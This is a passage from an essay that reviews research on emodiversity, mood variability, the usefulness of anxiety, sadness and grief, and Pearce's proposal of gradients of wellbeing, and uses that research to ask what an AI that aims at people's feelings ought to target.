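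The students' emodiversity scores may have been miscalculated. The students rated nine positive emotions from 1 for "never" to 5 for "most of the time". If those numbers went straight into the formula, emotions that a student never felt counted as part of her emotional life. A student who felt joy most of the time and no other positive emotion would score 1.95 instead of 0, on a scale with a maximum of 2.20. The published scores suggest that this happened. They average 2.16 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, whereas women in the French study, who also rated nine positive emotions but on a scale that started from zero, averaged 1.87 with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the students' scores do contain this mistake, they provide little evidence for or against a benefit from emodiversity.

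A study of families also counts against a general benefit from varied positive emotions. *Associations between caregiver‐adolescent emodiversity and internalizing symptoms* (Lougheed, Loveridge and colleagues, 2024) analysed two weeks of diaries from 175 pairs of Canadian teenagers and their caregivers, almost all of them parents. Caregivers with more varied positive emotions had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. But the paper also describes an earlier study of undergraduates with a result like the French one. Among students who felt a lot of negative emotion, those with less variety in it had more symptoms.

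All these studies compare people who already differ in emotional range. Kosakowski and Kaczmarek (2026) instead tried to create emotional variety in an experiment. They randomly assigned 210 Polish students to watch twelve minutes of film clips that were positive, negative, neutral, or a mix of positive and negative. The positive set included the café scene from *When Harry Met Sally*, and the negative set included a murder from *American History X*. Each student then received an offer of 2 złoty out of 20, supposedly from a stranger in another room who would keep the rest. If the student refused, neither would get anything.

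Kosakowski and Kaczmarek treated accepting the offer as the better outcome, because it benefits both people and requires some control over one's annoyance. They also measured the students' feelings, heart activity and breathing. Their final analysis used 149 students, after excluding outliers and incomplete records. Students were more likely to accept the offer after the mixed clips than after the negative ones, but not more likely than after the positive or neutral ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, students' feelings fell by 1.44 points after the negative clips and rose by 0.62 after the positive ones, but barely changed after the mixed and neutral clips. The pleasant clips seem to have cancelled out the effect of the unpleasant ones, and there is no sign that variety gave further benefit.

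This is a narrow test, since watching twelve minutes of film is not much like living a varied life. The two groups' clips also differed more clearly in pleasantness than in variety. The negative clips were meant to evoke fear, anger, disgust and sadness, and the positive ones only amusement and tenderness. If each clip produced only the intended emotion, the negative set scores 1.33 on the emodiversity formula and the positive set 0.64. And it isn't obvious that accepting 2 złoty out of 20 is healthier than refusing. Refusing might be justified anger, one of the emotions Nussbaum wants people to be able to feel.

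Overall, the case for variety in pleasant emotions is weak. People who feel many kinds of pleasant emotion also feel more pleasant emotion in total, which probably explains most of the apparent benefit. It's still sensible to suggest a choir to a man whose only pleasure is television, but an assistant that aimed at positive feeling would suggest that anyway.

Studies differ on whether variety in negative emotions helps or harms people. The most plausible finding is that people who already feel bad much of the time do better when they have more than one kind of bad feeling. An assistant could use this to help someone who has felt only shame for a month notice that he is also angry, and perhaps that he has reason to be. Because the finding is about people who already feel bad, it wouldn't justify making a contented person envious.

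### Do people with bigger emotional swings do better?

Researchers usually measure emotional swings, or affect variability, by the standard deviation of a person's ratings of their feelings over time. The simple association between this measure and wellbeing is fairly clearly negative. *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Marlies Houben and colleagues, in which people whose feelings fluctuated less were more satisfied with their lives. People with more symptoms of depression or borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships, fluctuated more. They also had more emotional inertia, meaning their feelings tended to persist from one moment to the next. Healthier people's feelings seem to stay within a moderate range and persist less.

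This may apply to pleasant feelings too. "Happiness is best kept stable", by Iris Mauss and three of the psychologists who later proposed emodiversity, reported that people whose positive emotion varied more had poorer psychological health. So even proponents of emotional variety don't recommend large swings.

However, part of the association comes from the rating scales. If a scale runs from 0 to 10 and a person's average is m, the variance of her ratings can't be larger than m(10 − m), which she reaches only if she gives nothing but zeros and tens. With an average of 5, the standard deviation can be as high as 5, if half her ratings are 0 and half are 10. With an average of 1, it can be at most 3, because she can give a 10 no more than one time in ten. With an average of 0, all her ratings must be 0.

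Most people report little negative affect most of the time, so their scores are near the bottom of the scale and have little room to vary. When someone becomes depressed, her scores move up towards the middle, and their standard deviation will tend to rise even if her feelings are no less stable than before. A study could therefore find that variability is correlated with depression mostly because depressed people feel worse on average.

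Dejonckheere and colleagues tested how much variability and similar measures add to average affect in predicting wellbeing. They combined 15 studies in which 1,777 people had repeatedly reported their feelings in daily life, and compared 16 measures, including average positive and negative affect, their standard deviations, inertia, and a version of emodiversity that used a different formula, the Gini coefficient. Most of the measures predicted wellbeing on their own. With average affect held constant, no other measure explained more than an additional 2% of the variance in depressive symptoms, 3% in life satisfaction or 7% in borderline symptoms. The emodiversity measures overlapped considerably with average affect and no longer significantly predicted depression once it was held constant.

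They also tested how well different sets of measures predicted the scores of people whose data they hadn't used to build the model. This matters because adding measures never worsens a model's fit to the original data, even if the extra measures are useless.

| Outcome | Variance predicted from averages | From averages and standard deviations | From the best selection of all 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
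| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

The extra measures made predictions of depression and life satisfaction slightly worse. Standard deviations did improve predictions of borderline personality symptoms, but psychiatrists define that disorder partly by unstable emotion, and one of the questionnaires asked about it directly.

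A later study, *Do complex affect dynamics improve predictions of psychological and behavioral outcomes?*, reached much the same conclusion for a far broader set of outcomes. Researchers collected daily reports from 314 adults for 28 days and tried to predict 117 psychological and behavioural outcomes. None of the more complicated measures improved the predictions by more than 5.3% over averages and standard deviations alone.

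The pattern of someone's emotions may still matter. Questionnaires about depression ask people how they have felt over the past week or two, and low mood and loss of pleasure are the two main symptoms of depression, so it isn't surprising that average feelings predict the answers best. Dejonckheere and colleagues didn't test whether people with more varied feelings have deeper friendships or make better decisions.

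Another objection is that most of these studies ignored what was happening to people at the time. Someone prompted at a random moment may be waiting for a bus, and her feelings then reveal little about how she copes. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how people respond to good or bad events. For example, depressed people can have about the same baseline level of the stress hormone cortisol as other people, but their levels take longer to fall after a stressful laboratory task. An average over the whole day could hide this difference.

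How we should judge a swing in feeling also depends on what caused it. Suppose two men's feelings both fall from 7 to 2. One has just heard that his sister is seriously ill, and the other has seen a stranger frown at him. Their standard deviations for the week might be identical, but only the second man's reaction suggests a problem. Affect variability is therefore a poor target in either direction. Raising it would probably do harm, and an AI that tried to lower it would have a reason to stop the first man from reacting to his sister's illness.

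### Telling emotions apart

People may benefit from being able to tell their emotions apart, whether or not they feel many of them. Psychologists call this ability emotion differentiation, or granularity. Quoidbach and colleagues think it may be a precondition for emodiversity. Their suggestion that specific emotions help people decide what to do fits differentiation better than it fits emodiversity. The man who phones his brother needs to know whether he feels guilty or angry, but he doesn't need to feel ten other emotions that week.

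Researchers usually measure differentiation by asking people to rate their emotions repeatedly. If a woman's ratings of anger, sadness and anxiety always rise and fall together, she probably isn't distinguishing between them. If she is angry but not sad after an argument, and sad but not angry after a funeral, her ratings will be less closely related, which gives her a higher differentiation score. Several studies have found that people who differentiate their negative emotions better are less depressed and react less strongly to stress.

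These results depend a lot on how researchers process their data. In *Does the Procedure Matter?*, Ecker, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026) listed the reasonable choices, such as how many missed prompts to tolerate and whether to include moments when a person felt no negative emotion, which combined into 192 ways of calculating the same score. They repeated the analysis across these combinations, a method called multiverse analysis, in three German datasets with between 163 and 406 participants. The link between differentiation and depression wasn't robust in any of the three. In one dataset, people who differentiated more reacted less to stress however the researchers calculated the score, but this result wasn't robust in the other two. The choice that mattered most varied from one analysis to the next.

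Even so, knowing what one feels may still be useful. The differentiation score measures this knowledge only indirectly, and a man whose job makes him anxious and angry at the same time every day would score badly even if he understood both feelings perfectly. Nobody should train an assistant to raise the widow's score, but it can still ask whether she is dreading the memorial lunch or feeling guilty about not wanting to go, because the answer will affect what she should do.

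### Being able to feel

None of these studies tested Nussbaum's claim, because diaries don't show what a person is able to feel. To measure that, a researcher would have to observe how people respond to events, as the laboratory studies of recovery do. Even that would be an imperfect guide, because a paramedic who stays calm at the scene of a crash may still be capable of fear, and may feel it when she gets home.

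The argument for emotional capability therefore has to rest mostly on what we think a good life involves. A hedonist can value the capacity for joy because it leads to joy, and the capacity for fear so far as it keeps people safe, but will see no loss if someone who is safe and happy can no longer feel dread. Nussbaum's view implies that there would be a loss, at least for emotions like grief that are closely connected to caring about other people. Suppose a drug would make the widow cheerful by making her unable to miss anyone. Many people would want her to refuse it even if it improved her mood for the rest of her life. Their reaction is a kind of evidence for Nussbaum's view, although it may partly come from suspecting that the drug would also weaken her love for the friends she still has.

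Targeting capability also avoids the main problem with targeting emodiversity, which gives an AI a reason to disturb a calm and happy life. Nussbaum asks only that everyone be above some threshold of ability. A woman who could grieve, love and get angry if the occasion arose has what she needs, and an AI would mostly have to avoid taking that ability away.

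## What do anxiety and sadness do, and could it be done without feeling bad?

Nussbaum wants people to be able to grieve and get angry whether or not these emotions are useful. Others defend unpleasant feelings because they are useful. Anxiety might keep people away from danger, and sadness might help them give up on plans that aren't working. If so, an AI that made people less anxious this week could leave them worse off next year, even by a hedonist's standards. But even a useful feeling could be replaced if something less unpleasant had the same effect.

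### Why most anxiety is a false alarm

People put up with smoke detectors that go off when they burn the toast, because a detector that ignored toast might also ignore a fire. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse thinks natural selection made a similar trade-off in the body's defences. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the idea to anxiety, pain, vomiting and coughing, which usually do little harm compared with the disasters they can prevent.

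Suppose an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Running away costs C, whether or not there is a lion. If there is one and the animal stays, it loses H. When the chance of a lion is p, staying has an expected cost of p × H. If running away gives complete protection, it is the better choice whenever C is less than p × H, which means whenever

p > C/H

In Nesse's example, running uses 100 calories (C) and a lion attack does harm equivalent to 10,000 calories (H), so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If it hears 100 noises that each have a 1% chance of being a lion, running from all of them uses 10,000 calories and prevents an average of one attack, which would have done the same amount of harm. The animal breaks even, although on average 99 of its 100 alarms are false. If each noise had a 5% chance of being a lion, running from all of them would prevent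 an average of 50,000 calories of harm for the same 10,000 calories of running, even though about 95 of the alarms would be false.

The figure of 99 in 100 applies only to alarms right at the threshold. Many noises are much louder than that, and a larger share of those come from lions. In an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse works out how many alarms would be false overall. He assumes that the loudness of harmless noises and the loudness of dangerous ones follow separate bell curves, with a higher average for the dangerous noises. The further apart the two averages are, the easier it is to tell a lion from a mouse.

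| Cost of harm compared with cost of alarm | Share of noises that signal danger | Distance between the averages | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2 standard deviations | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 standard deviations | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 2 standard deviations | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4 standard deviations | 65% |

Nesse couldn't find real measurements of these curves, so the percentages are only illustrations. They do show that a well-adjusted system can produce many false alarms, so someone who spent the week worrying about things that never happened may have nothing wrong with her.

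If so many alarms are false, it should be safe to relieve many of them. Nesse thinks life is vastly better now that doctors can usually control pain, vomiting and anxiety. He warns doctors against the "clinician's illusion" of mistaking a defence for the disease, but also against withholding treatment out of loyalty to a theory that defences are useful.

Relieving a symptom occasionally does serious harm. Codeine can suppress the cough that clears a patient's lungs after surgery, and the patient may get pneumonia. Blocking a fever only slightly prolongs chickenpox, but people with the gut infection Shigella shouldn't take drugs that stop diarrhoea. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, concludes that blocking these responses is worthwhile only if we can anticipate when one is likely to be essential. An AI that soothed every worry would ignore this condition, and an important worry may feel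 much like any other.

The last two rows of the table suggest that an assistant could reduce anxiety better by helping people get information than by simply calming them. Suppose a man lies awake because he has found a lump in his neck. Calming him down would usually be harmless but occasionally disastrous. The assistant could instead ask how long the lump has been there and help him get an appointment on Monday. Better information moves the two curves apart. In Nesse's example, this cuts false alarms from 89% to 65% of the total, while the animal still misses fewer than 0.1% of real dangers.

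Nesse's formula leaves out how anxiety feels. He counts the calories a panic burns, but a person deciding how anxious to be should also count the dread. If the dread is four times as bad as the loss of calories, C rises from 1 to 5 and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. A level of anxiety that was ideal for our ancestors' survival could therefore be too high for our wellbeing, even if we still lived among lions. Nesse also points out that having a panic attack makes another more likely, because people react as if they had met a real danger. Drugs that block panic may therefore help to reset the threshold as well as relieve the attack.

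### What happens to people who feel little fear

If anxiety protects people, those with less of it should have more accidents. William Lee, Michael Wadsworth and Matthew Hotopf tested this with people born in Britain in 1946, whose teachers had rated their anxiety at age 13. Marginal Revolution's *The benefits, and costs, of anxiety* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that 0.1% of the anxious teenagers died in accidents before they were 25, compared with 0.72% of the others.

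That large difference depends on very few deaths. The analysis covered 4,070 people, so if the two groups were about the same size, roughly two anxious people and fifteen others died in accidents. When the researchers used teachers' ratings from age 15 instead, the accident death rate of the less anxious teenagers was 1.8 times that of the others, down from 5.9 times. Anxiety also seemed to be harmful later in life. According to the British Psychological Society, the anxious group had higher death rates after 25 because more of them died of illness.

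In a later conference talk, *Does anxiety keep you safe?*, Lee looked for the same effect in 125,923 people from six large datasets and didn't find it. Those with higher anxiety were no less likely to die from injuries before the age of 30, and they were more likely to die overall. The earlier effect was probably due to chance, since it was based on a handful of deaths and disappeared in a sample thirty times as large. Lee considered whether anxiety used to protect people and no longer does, which is also possible because cars and workplaces have become safer.

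Studies of death from all causes have mixed results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Neuroticism May Postpone Death for Some* describes data on more than 500,000 people in Britain. Those with more of one aspect of neuroticism, which involves worry and feeling vulnerable, had lower mortality regardless of how healthy they said they were. The researchers suggest that worriers may be more vigilant about their health. Nautilus' *Does your personality put you at a higher risk of dying* links neuroticism as a whole to higher mortality, based on an analysis of more than half a million people on four continents. Meier, Mattheisen and colleagues' *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders* used Danish national records and found that people with these disorders had a higher risk of both natural and unnatural death.

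These studies mostly compare people who have some fear with people who have more. A woman known as S.M. has almost none, because of damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, on both sides of her brain. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to scare her. She had said for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. But at an exotic pet shop, she held one for more than three minutes, stroked its scales, touched its tongue and said, "This is so cool!" She asked 15 times whether she could touch the larger snakes, although the shop assistant kept telling her they weren't safe. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10.

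At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and frightened one by poking him in the head. She also rated 50 emotion words in an electronic diary at 156 random moments over three months. She always gave "afraid", "scared" and "nervous" the lowest rating, and "fearless" had the highest average. She did feel other emotions, including anger and sadness.

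People have held S.M. up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think her lack of fear is partly responsible, because she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them. But she is a single case, she lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, and her brain damage might have affected more than her fear. On the other hand, she may be immune to post-traumatic stress disorder, and two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing her condition thought she was resilient and even heroic.

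Her encounter with the snakes and the tarantula is more informative than her history, because the researchers could see both what she knew and what she did. She knew that people consider snakes dangerous and said she disliked them, but she had to be stopped from touching a tarantula that might have bitten her. Without fear, her knowledge had little effect on her behaviour.

*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) reports that three patients with such damage had panic attacks when they breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, so S.M.'s diary doesn't prove that people with her condition can't feel fear at all. The patients' brains could apparently produce fear in response to a change inside the body, though not to a snake. A developer who wanted an AI to preserve people's emotional capability would therefore have to ask what a person can fear, as well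 as whether she can feel fear.

People probably need some fear, but there is little reason to think that those with an ordinary amount would be safer with more.

### What sadness might be for

Sadness usually comes after something has gone wrong. One theory is that it helps people give up on goals they keep failing to reach. Suppose a man has failed the entrance exam for medical school four times. While he is hopeful, he will probably keep applying. If he becomes discouraged enough, he may stop and save his effort for another career.

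Wrosch and Miller (2009), in *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful*, tested this theory with 97 girls in Vancouver, who were aged 15 to 19 when they joined and mostly at high risk of depression. The girls filled in a questionnaire about depressive symptoms four times over 19 months. The first three times, they also rated statements such as "It's easy for me to reduce my effort towards the goal" to show how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal.

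The girls with more symptoms at the start became better at letting go of goals over the following year, while those with few symptoms hardly changed. Initial symptoms accounted for about 21% of the differences in how much the girls improved. Girls who had improved more had fewer symptoms six months later, even when Wrosch and Miller controlled for earlier symptoms. We would expect this if low mood helps people give up a hopeless goal and then lifts once they do.

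However, the first result only just reached statistical significance, and nobody observed the girls giving up actual goals. *Well-Being as a Resource for Goal Reengagement* (Haase, Singer and colleagues, 2021), which Wrosch co-wrote, followed 124 students in Montreal for 13 months and didn't find the same pattern. Students who had felt more negative affect did not become better at letting go of goals. If anything they became slightly worse, though this could easily be chance. The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because their samples differ and general negative affect includes anger and guilt as well as low mood.

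Haase and colleagues also found that students with more positive affect, life satisfaction and purpose became better at taking up new goals. A second study of German students moving into work gave similar results. So sadness may help the man stop applying to medical school, but feeling good may do more to help him take up a new goal.

Taking up a new goal may also matter more than letting go of the old one. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the ability to let go of goals correlated 0.08 with wellbeing, compared with 0.19 for the ability to take up new ones. The 2025 review covers 235 studies and rates the evidence on goal adjustment as low to moderate, partly because so many of the studies measured everything at a single point in time. An assistant trying to help the failed applicant shouldn't make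 him sad, but if he is already sad, it shouldn't rush to restore his confidence in a fifth attempt.

### Does sadness make people think more carefully?

The psychologist Joseph Forgas argues that a mildly bad mood improves thinking. His 2013 review, *Don't Worry, Be Sad!*, describes experiments in which negative mood improved memory, reduced errors of judgment and made people more effective with others. He thinks a bad mood acts as an alarm that makes people attend to the details in front of them. A good mood signals that things are safe and familiar, so people rely more on what they already believe.

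Researchers usually create these moods with happy or sad films, but one study used the weather. People remembered more when bad weather had put them in a bad mood, according to UNSW's *Why bad moods are good for you*, Forgas's account for general readers. In another experiment, which the British Psychological Society summarises, people watched a happy or sad film and then videos of suspects who denied stealing a cinema ticket. The sad viewers were more sceptical of all the suspects and also better at spotting the liars.

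It is less clear how far these results would hold up elsewhere. Many of the experiments come from Forgas's own laboratory, and few large, preregistered studies have tried to repeat them. Justin Storbeck and Gerald Clore independently found that sad people were less likely to "remember" words that weren't on a list. But Jeffrey Huntsinger, Linda Isbell and Clore later argued that mood has no fixed link to careful thinking. They proposed that a good mood encourages people to keep thinking the way they already are, so happy people who start out focused on detail can become more attentive to it.

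Wrosch and Miller based part of their argument on a related idea, "depressive realism", the claim that depressed people see the world more accurately. It goes back to a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students judged how much control they had over a light, and the non-depressed ones overestimated it. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with two samples and didn't find the effect. Their result is a reason to be cautious about the whole literature, though it doesn't refute Forgas, who studies passing moods.

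Even if all of his results are right, they concern mild moods and small tasks. A woman in a slightly bad mood may be more suspicious when a caller claims to be from her bank. She would be just as safe in a good mood if an assistant told her that the number was fake.

### Ordinary low mood and depression

In 2009, the biologist Paul Andrews and the psychiatrist J. Anderson Thomson made the much bolder claim that depression itself evolved to help people analyse complex problems. Suppose a woman learns that her husband is having an affair. She has to work out whether to leave, how leaving would affect the children, and how she would pay the rent. On their view, depression makes her think about this over and over, and takes away her interest in things that might distract her, such as parties and food. Her thinking is slow and painful, but it breaks the problem into parts she can solve.

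One difficulty is that the repetitive thinking of depressed people, called rumination, often gets nowhere. Susan Nolen-Hoeksema found that people who ruminate more tend to have longer and worse depressions. In experiments she ran with Sonja Lyubomirsky, students in a low mood spent a few minutes either dwelling on their feelings or thinking about something else. Those who dwelt on their feelings then came up with worse solutions to problems with friends and family. Andrews and Thomson can reply that a few minutes is too short for a hard problem, and that thinking about one's feelings differs from thinking about an affair. But the official symptoms of depression include difficulty concentrating and indecisiveness, which would be odd in a state that evolved for analysis.

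Some evidence supports the view that depression evolved because it is useful. Bettina von Helversen and colleagues gave people a task similar to hiring, in which they saw the options one at a time and couldn't return to earlier ones. Depressed patients did better than healthy people because they searched for longer before choosing. Depression may therefore be an advantage in this kind of task, but this is weak evidence that it evolved to provide that advantage, since anyone who was pessimistic about the first few options would search for longer.

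Much of the confusion arises because "depression" can mean either a low mood or a psychiatric disorder. Wrosch and Miller say they mean the low mood that can follow ordinary events, and they excluded girls with a history of psychiatric disorder. The girls they studied averaged 7.5 on a scale that went up to 66. A psychiatrist diagnoses major depression when someone has at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of pleasure, nearly every day for two weeks, and the symptoms cause serious distress or make it hard to function. A discouraged applicant who sleeps badly for a few nights doesn't meet those criteria.

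The smoke detector principle doesn't remove this distinction. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* reports that Nesse and colleagues suggested extending the principle from panic to depression. If they are right, many episodes of low mood will be normal even though they achieve nothing. But the mechanism that produces low mood can also malfunction, just as a smoke detector that has been ringing for six months with no fire is probably broken. An assistant should help someone with severe depression get treatment, rather than tell her that the depression is helping her think.

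### Could smaller pleasures do the work of pain?

David Pearce, who wants to abolish all suffering, accepts that feelings carry information but argues that they could still do so if the whole range moved upwards. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he put online in 1995, and in later essays, he imagines people who are always happy, but to varying degrees. If we now live between −10 and 10, our descendants might live between 70 and 100. Bad news would still lower their mood, but only from wonderful to very good.

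Pearce calls these differences "gradients" of wellbeing. He distinguishes them from constant bliss, which would leave people with no reason to respond to anything. As evidence that something like this is possible, he points to people who are temperamentally cheerful nearly all the time and still work, fall in love and check for traffic before crossing the road.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose a cook's mood is 3, and resting her hand on a hot pan lowers it to −5. If we add 90 to both numbers, her mood falls from 93 to 85. Moving her hand gains her 8 points in either case. Adding the same amount to every score never changes which of two ways to spend the next minute scores higher.

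But we can't tell from the arithmetic whether she would move her hand quickly enough. Pain interrupts whatever else a person is doing, and a slightly less wonderful feeling might not. Crisp proposed that a pleasant experience is one we want for how it feels. On that view, if 85 made the cook desperate for the feeling to stop, the feeling would be unpleasant, whatever number we gave it. If it didn't, she might leave her hand there until she had finished what she was saying.

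Pearce could reply that people often leave one pleasure for a greater one without any desperation, as when a child gets out of a warm bath to have cake. This reply works well for slow decisions. Someone could leave a job she enjoys for one she would enjoy more, and the applicant could drop medicine because the thought of teaching pleased him more. It works less well for sudden dangers like hot pans, but there Pearce can appeal to reflexes, or to artificial sensors that would protect us without any feeling. S.M.'s case doesn't test his view, because she lost the warning instead of getting a milder one. It does show that knowing about a danger may not be enough to make someone avoid it, so whatever replaced fear would have to control behaviour as well as provide information.

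Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a different worry in his 2009 essay *Serious Stories*. Stories about utopias tend to be dull because stories need conflict, which usually involves pain. If nobody would want to read about a life without pain, perhaps nobody should want to live one. But most people wouldn't want to live through the plot of a good novel either. Yudkowsky doesn't want to keep the kind of agony that simply breaks people, but he is much more hesitant about removing all pain. He considers a smaller change that would make pains weaker and pleasures stronger without eliminating either.

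His hesitation is reasonable, partly because a small change would be easier to undo. But the argument from stories is weak. Readers want danger in a thriller because they are safe themselves. And Pearce's world could contain plenty of failure and struggle. A chess player can mind losing a long game and still have enjoyed all of it.

### Jo Cameron

Pearce often cites Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. In her mid-sixties, she had a hand operation that is usually very painful afterwards, and she didn't need painkillers. Her anaesthetist put her in touch with geneticists. She told them that childbirth hadn't really hurt, and that she sometimes realised she was burning herself only when she smelled burning skin. She also said that she never panicked, even in a recent car accident, and she got the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires.

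Abdella Habib, James Cox and colleagues published an explanation in 2019. An enzyme called FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less effective, and she lacks a piece of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide. In 2023 the same group reported that FAAH-OUT normally helps keep FAAH active, and that losing part of it also changes the activity of many other genes, including some involved in mood and wound healing.

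Cameron's life shows that a person can teach, marry, bring up children and reach old age with very little pain or anxiety. This is surprising because, according to Nesse, people born unable to feel any pain tend to die in early adulthood. Cameron's case also makes S.M.'s troubles look less inevitable. But the two women differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. S.M. has brain damage and lives among people who have threatened to kill her, while Cameron has a rare mutation and lives in the Scottish Highlands.

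Her condition has done her some harm. Besides the cuts and burns, she had severe arthritis in her hip that she hadn't noticed, and she has mild memory lapses, which high levels of anandamide might explain. Her case shows that such a life is possible, but not how risky it is, because researchers met her only after she had lived long enough to need surgery. If someone else with the same mutation had died at 20 after ignoring a burst appendix, nobody would have written a paper about her.

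Her case is also weaker evidence for gradients of wellbeing than it may seem. Testing Pearce's theory would require recording her mood from hour to hour and checking whether small dips guide what she does. Her score of zero on a questionnaire doesn't measure this. She may instead stay safe because of habit, advice and a husband who notices when she is bleeding.

Other people can't easily become like her either. In 2016, an experimental drug that blocked FAAH killed a volunteer in the French city of Rennes, probably because it affected other enzymes too. A safer drug of the same type, made by Pfizer, raised anandamide in people with painful arthritis of the knee but relieved their pain no better than a placebo. Cameron has had her mutation since conception, and it affects more than one gene, so taking a drug for a few weeks may not reproduce its effects.

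### Emotional blunting on antidepressants

Far more people have had their feelings changed by antidepressants. Many say these drugs blunt their emotions, so that good and bad events both affect them less. Blunting narrows the range of feeling, which is almost the opposite of Pearce's proposal to shift the range upwards and keep the dips.

Guy Goodwin, Jonathan Price and colleagues surveyed 669 patients who were taking antidepressants for depression, and 46% reported some emotional blunting. John Read, Claire Cartwright and Kerry Gibson surveyed 1,829 people in New Zealand who had taken antidepressants. In that survey, 60% said they had felt emotionally numb and 39% said they had cared less about other people, but about 83% said the drugs had reduced their depression. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high.

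The drugs don't cause all of the blunting. Depression itself can make people feel numb, and in Goodwin and colleagues' survey, blunting correlated at about 0.5 with how depressed the patients still were. A man who feels nothing at his daughter's wedding may therefore need less medication or better treatment for his depression.

Experiments on healthy people avoid this problem. Christelle Langley, Barbara Sahakian and colleagues gave 66 volunteers either the antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. In a task where people had to learn from feedback which option was better, those on escitalopram responded less to the feedback. That fits the idea that flattening the ups and downs of feeling makes it harder for people to learn. But the escitalopram group did about as well as the placebo group on many other tests, and nobody knows how much a difference in one laboratory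 task matters in ordinary life.

Patients disagree about whether blunting is bad. When Price, Goodwin and Victoria Cole interviewed people who had experienced it, some were relieved that distressing emotions no longer overwhelmed them. Others missed being able to cry or enjoy music, or found that they had stopped caring about their work and families. Some felt both ways at different times. Someone who was close to suicide may welcome numbness at first and want her feelings back a few months later.

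An average mood score would hide most of this. Suppose a woman's feelings used to swing between −6 and 6 and now stay between −1 and 1. Her average might be about zero both before and after, whether she thinks the drug saved her life or took away everything she cared about. An assistant would have to ask her which she thinks. It should also tell her to see her doctor before she changes the dose, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or bring the depression back.

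## Should an AI try to relieve grief?

Grief is the hardest case for an AI that targets mood. If a widow feels dreadful most of the time two months after her husband's death, an assistant that aims to increase her positive feelings relative to her negative ones has a strong reason to make her grieve less. Many people who would welcome a cure for her toothache would object to this even if it worked, because her grief is a response to losing someone she loved.

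In *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, Nesse (2005) imagines a drug that safely prevents grief. Doctors should prescribe the drug freely if grief is only a malfunction, but more carefully if grief benefits people.

### Why people grieve

The psychiatrist John Bowlby traced grief to infancy. A baby who protests when his mother leaves, and despairs if she stays away, is more likely to be kept close and to survive. Adults form similar bonds with their partners, and they protest and despair when a partner dies. The psychologist John Archer concluded that grief is a by-product of attachment. A bond has to last while the other person is away, or a wife would stop caring about her husband whenever he took a long journey. The same bond keeps her yearning for him after he dies. Archer thinks grief does people too much harm to be useful in itself.

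Nesse isn't convinced, because fever also weakens people but still helps them fight infections. He suggests that natural selection turned ordinary sadness into a special response to death. A mother whose child has just drowned searches, calls for help and gets her other children out of the water. Later she goes over what she could have done differently and keeps the others away from the river. The prospect of such pain also makes people look after each other. But Nesse admits that the response is crude. People often feel guilty about deaths they couldn't have prevented, and the widow can no longer protect her husband.

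If he is right, the benefits of grief go mostly to the griever's relatives. Nesse therefore sees no personal disadvantage in taking the drug, on his theory or Archer's, but he worries that families would care less for each other if everybody took it. An AI company with a billion users would have to consider that possibility, whereas a doctor with one patient could probably ignore it.

*Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment* (Winegard, Reynolds and colleagues, 2014) proposes that grief is a signal to other people. It describes a widow who has walked a mile to her husband's grave every weekend for two years, in rain and snow. Because he can't repay her, her neighbours can see that she forms bonds without calculating what she will gain, which makes her a good friend to have.

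Grief is a reliable signal of loyalty only if people who fake it give up more than loyal people do. Winegard and colleagues argue that they do, since a manipulative person could use the time to find someone new to exploit. Robert Kurzban's blog post *Good Grief* (2014) replies that loyal people have better things to do as well, which is why the widow's walks seemed puzzling. Kurzban also points out that a man who cheats strangers may still mourn his parents. And even if the theory explains why the widow would look sad in front of the neighbours, it doesn't explain why she would be sad when she is alone.

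### How people recover

If grief did bereaved people much good, those who felt little of it should do worse later. Testing this properly requires knowing how people were doing before the death. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) covers 205 older Americans who were interviewed roughly three years before their husband or wife died, then again 6 and 18 months after the death. Bonanno and colleagues grouped them by how their symptoms of depression had changed.

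| Pattern | Depression before the death | Depression afterwards | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low | No marked rise at 6 or 18 months | 45.9% |
| Chronic grief | Low | Raised at both 6 and 18 months | 15.6% |
| Common grief | Low | Raised at 6 months, back to normal by 18 | 10.7% |
| Improvement | High | Lower at both 6 and 18 months | 10.2% |
| Chronic depression | High | Still high at both | 7.8% |

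The other 9.8% followed rarer patterns, including the 3.9% whose depression rose only after the six-month interview. This small share gives little support to the old belief that people who don't grieve at once will suffer for it later. The pattern most people expect, called "common grief", was fairly infrequent.

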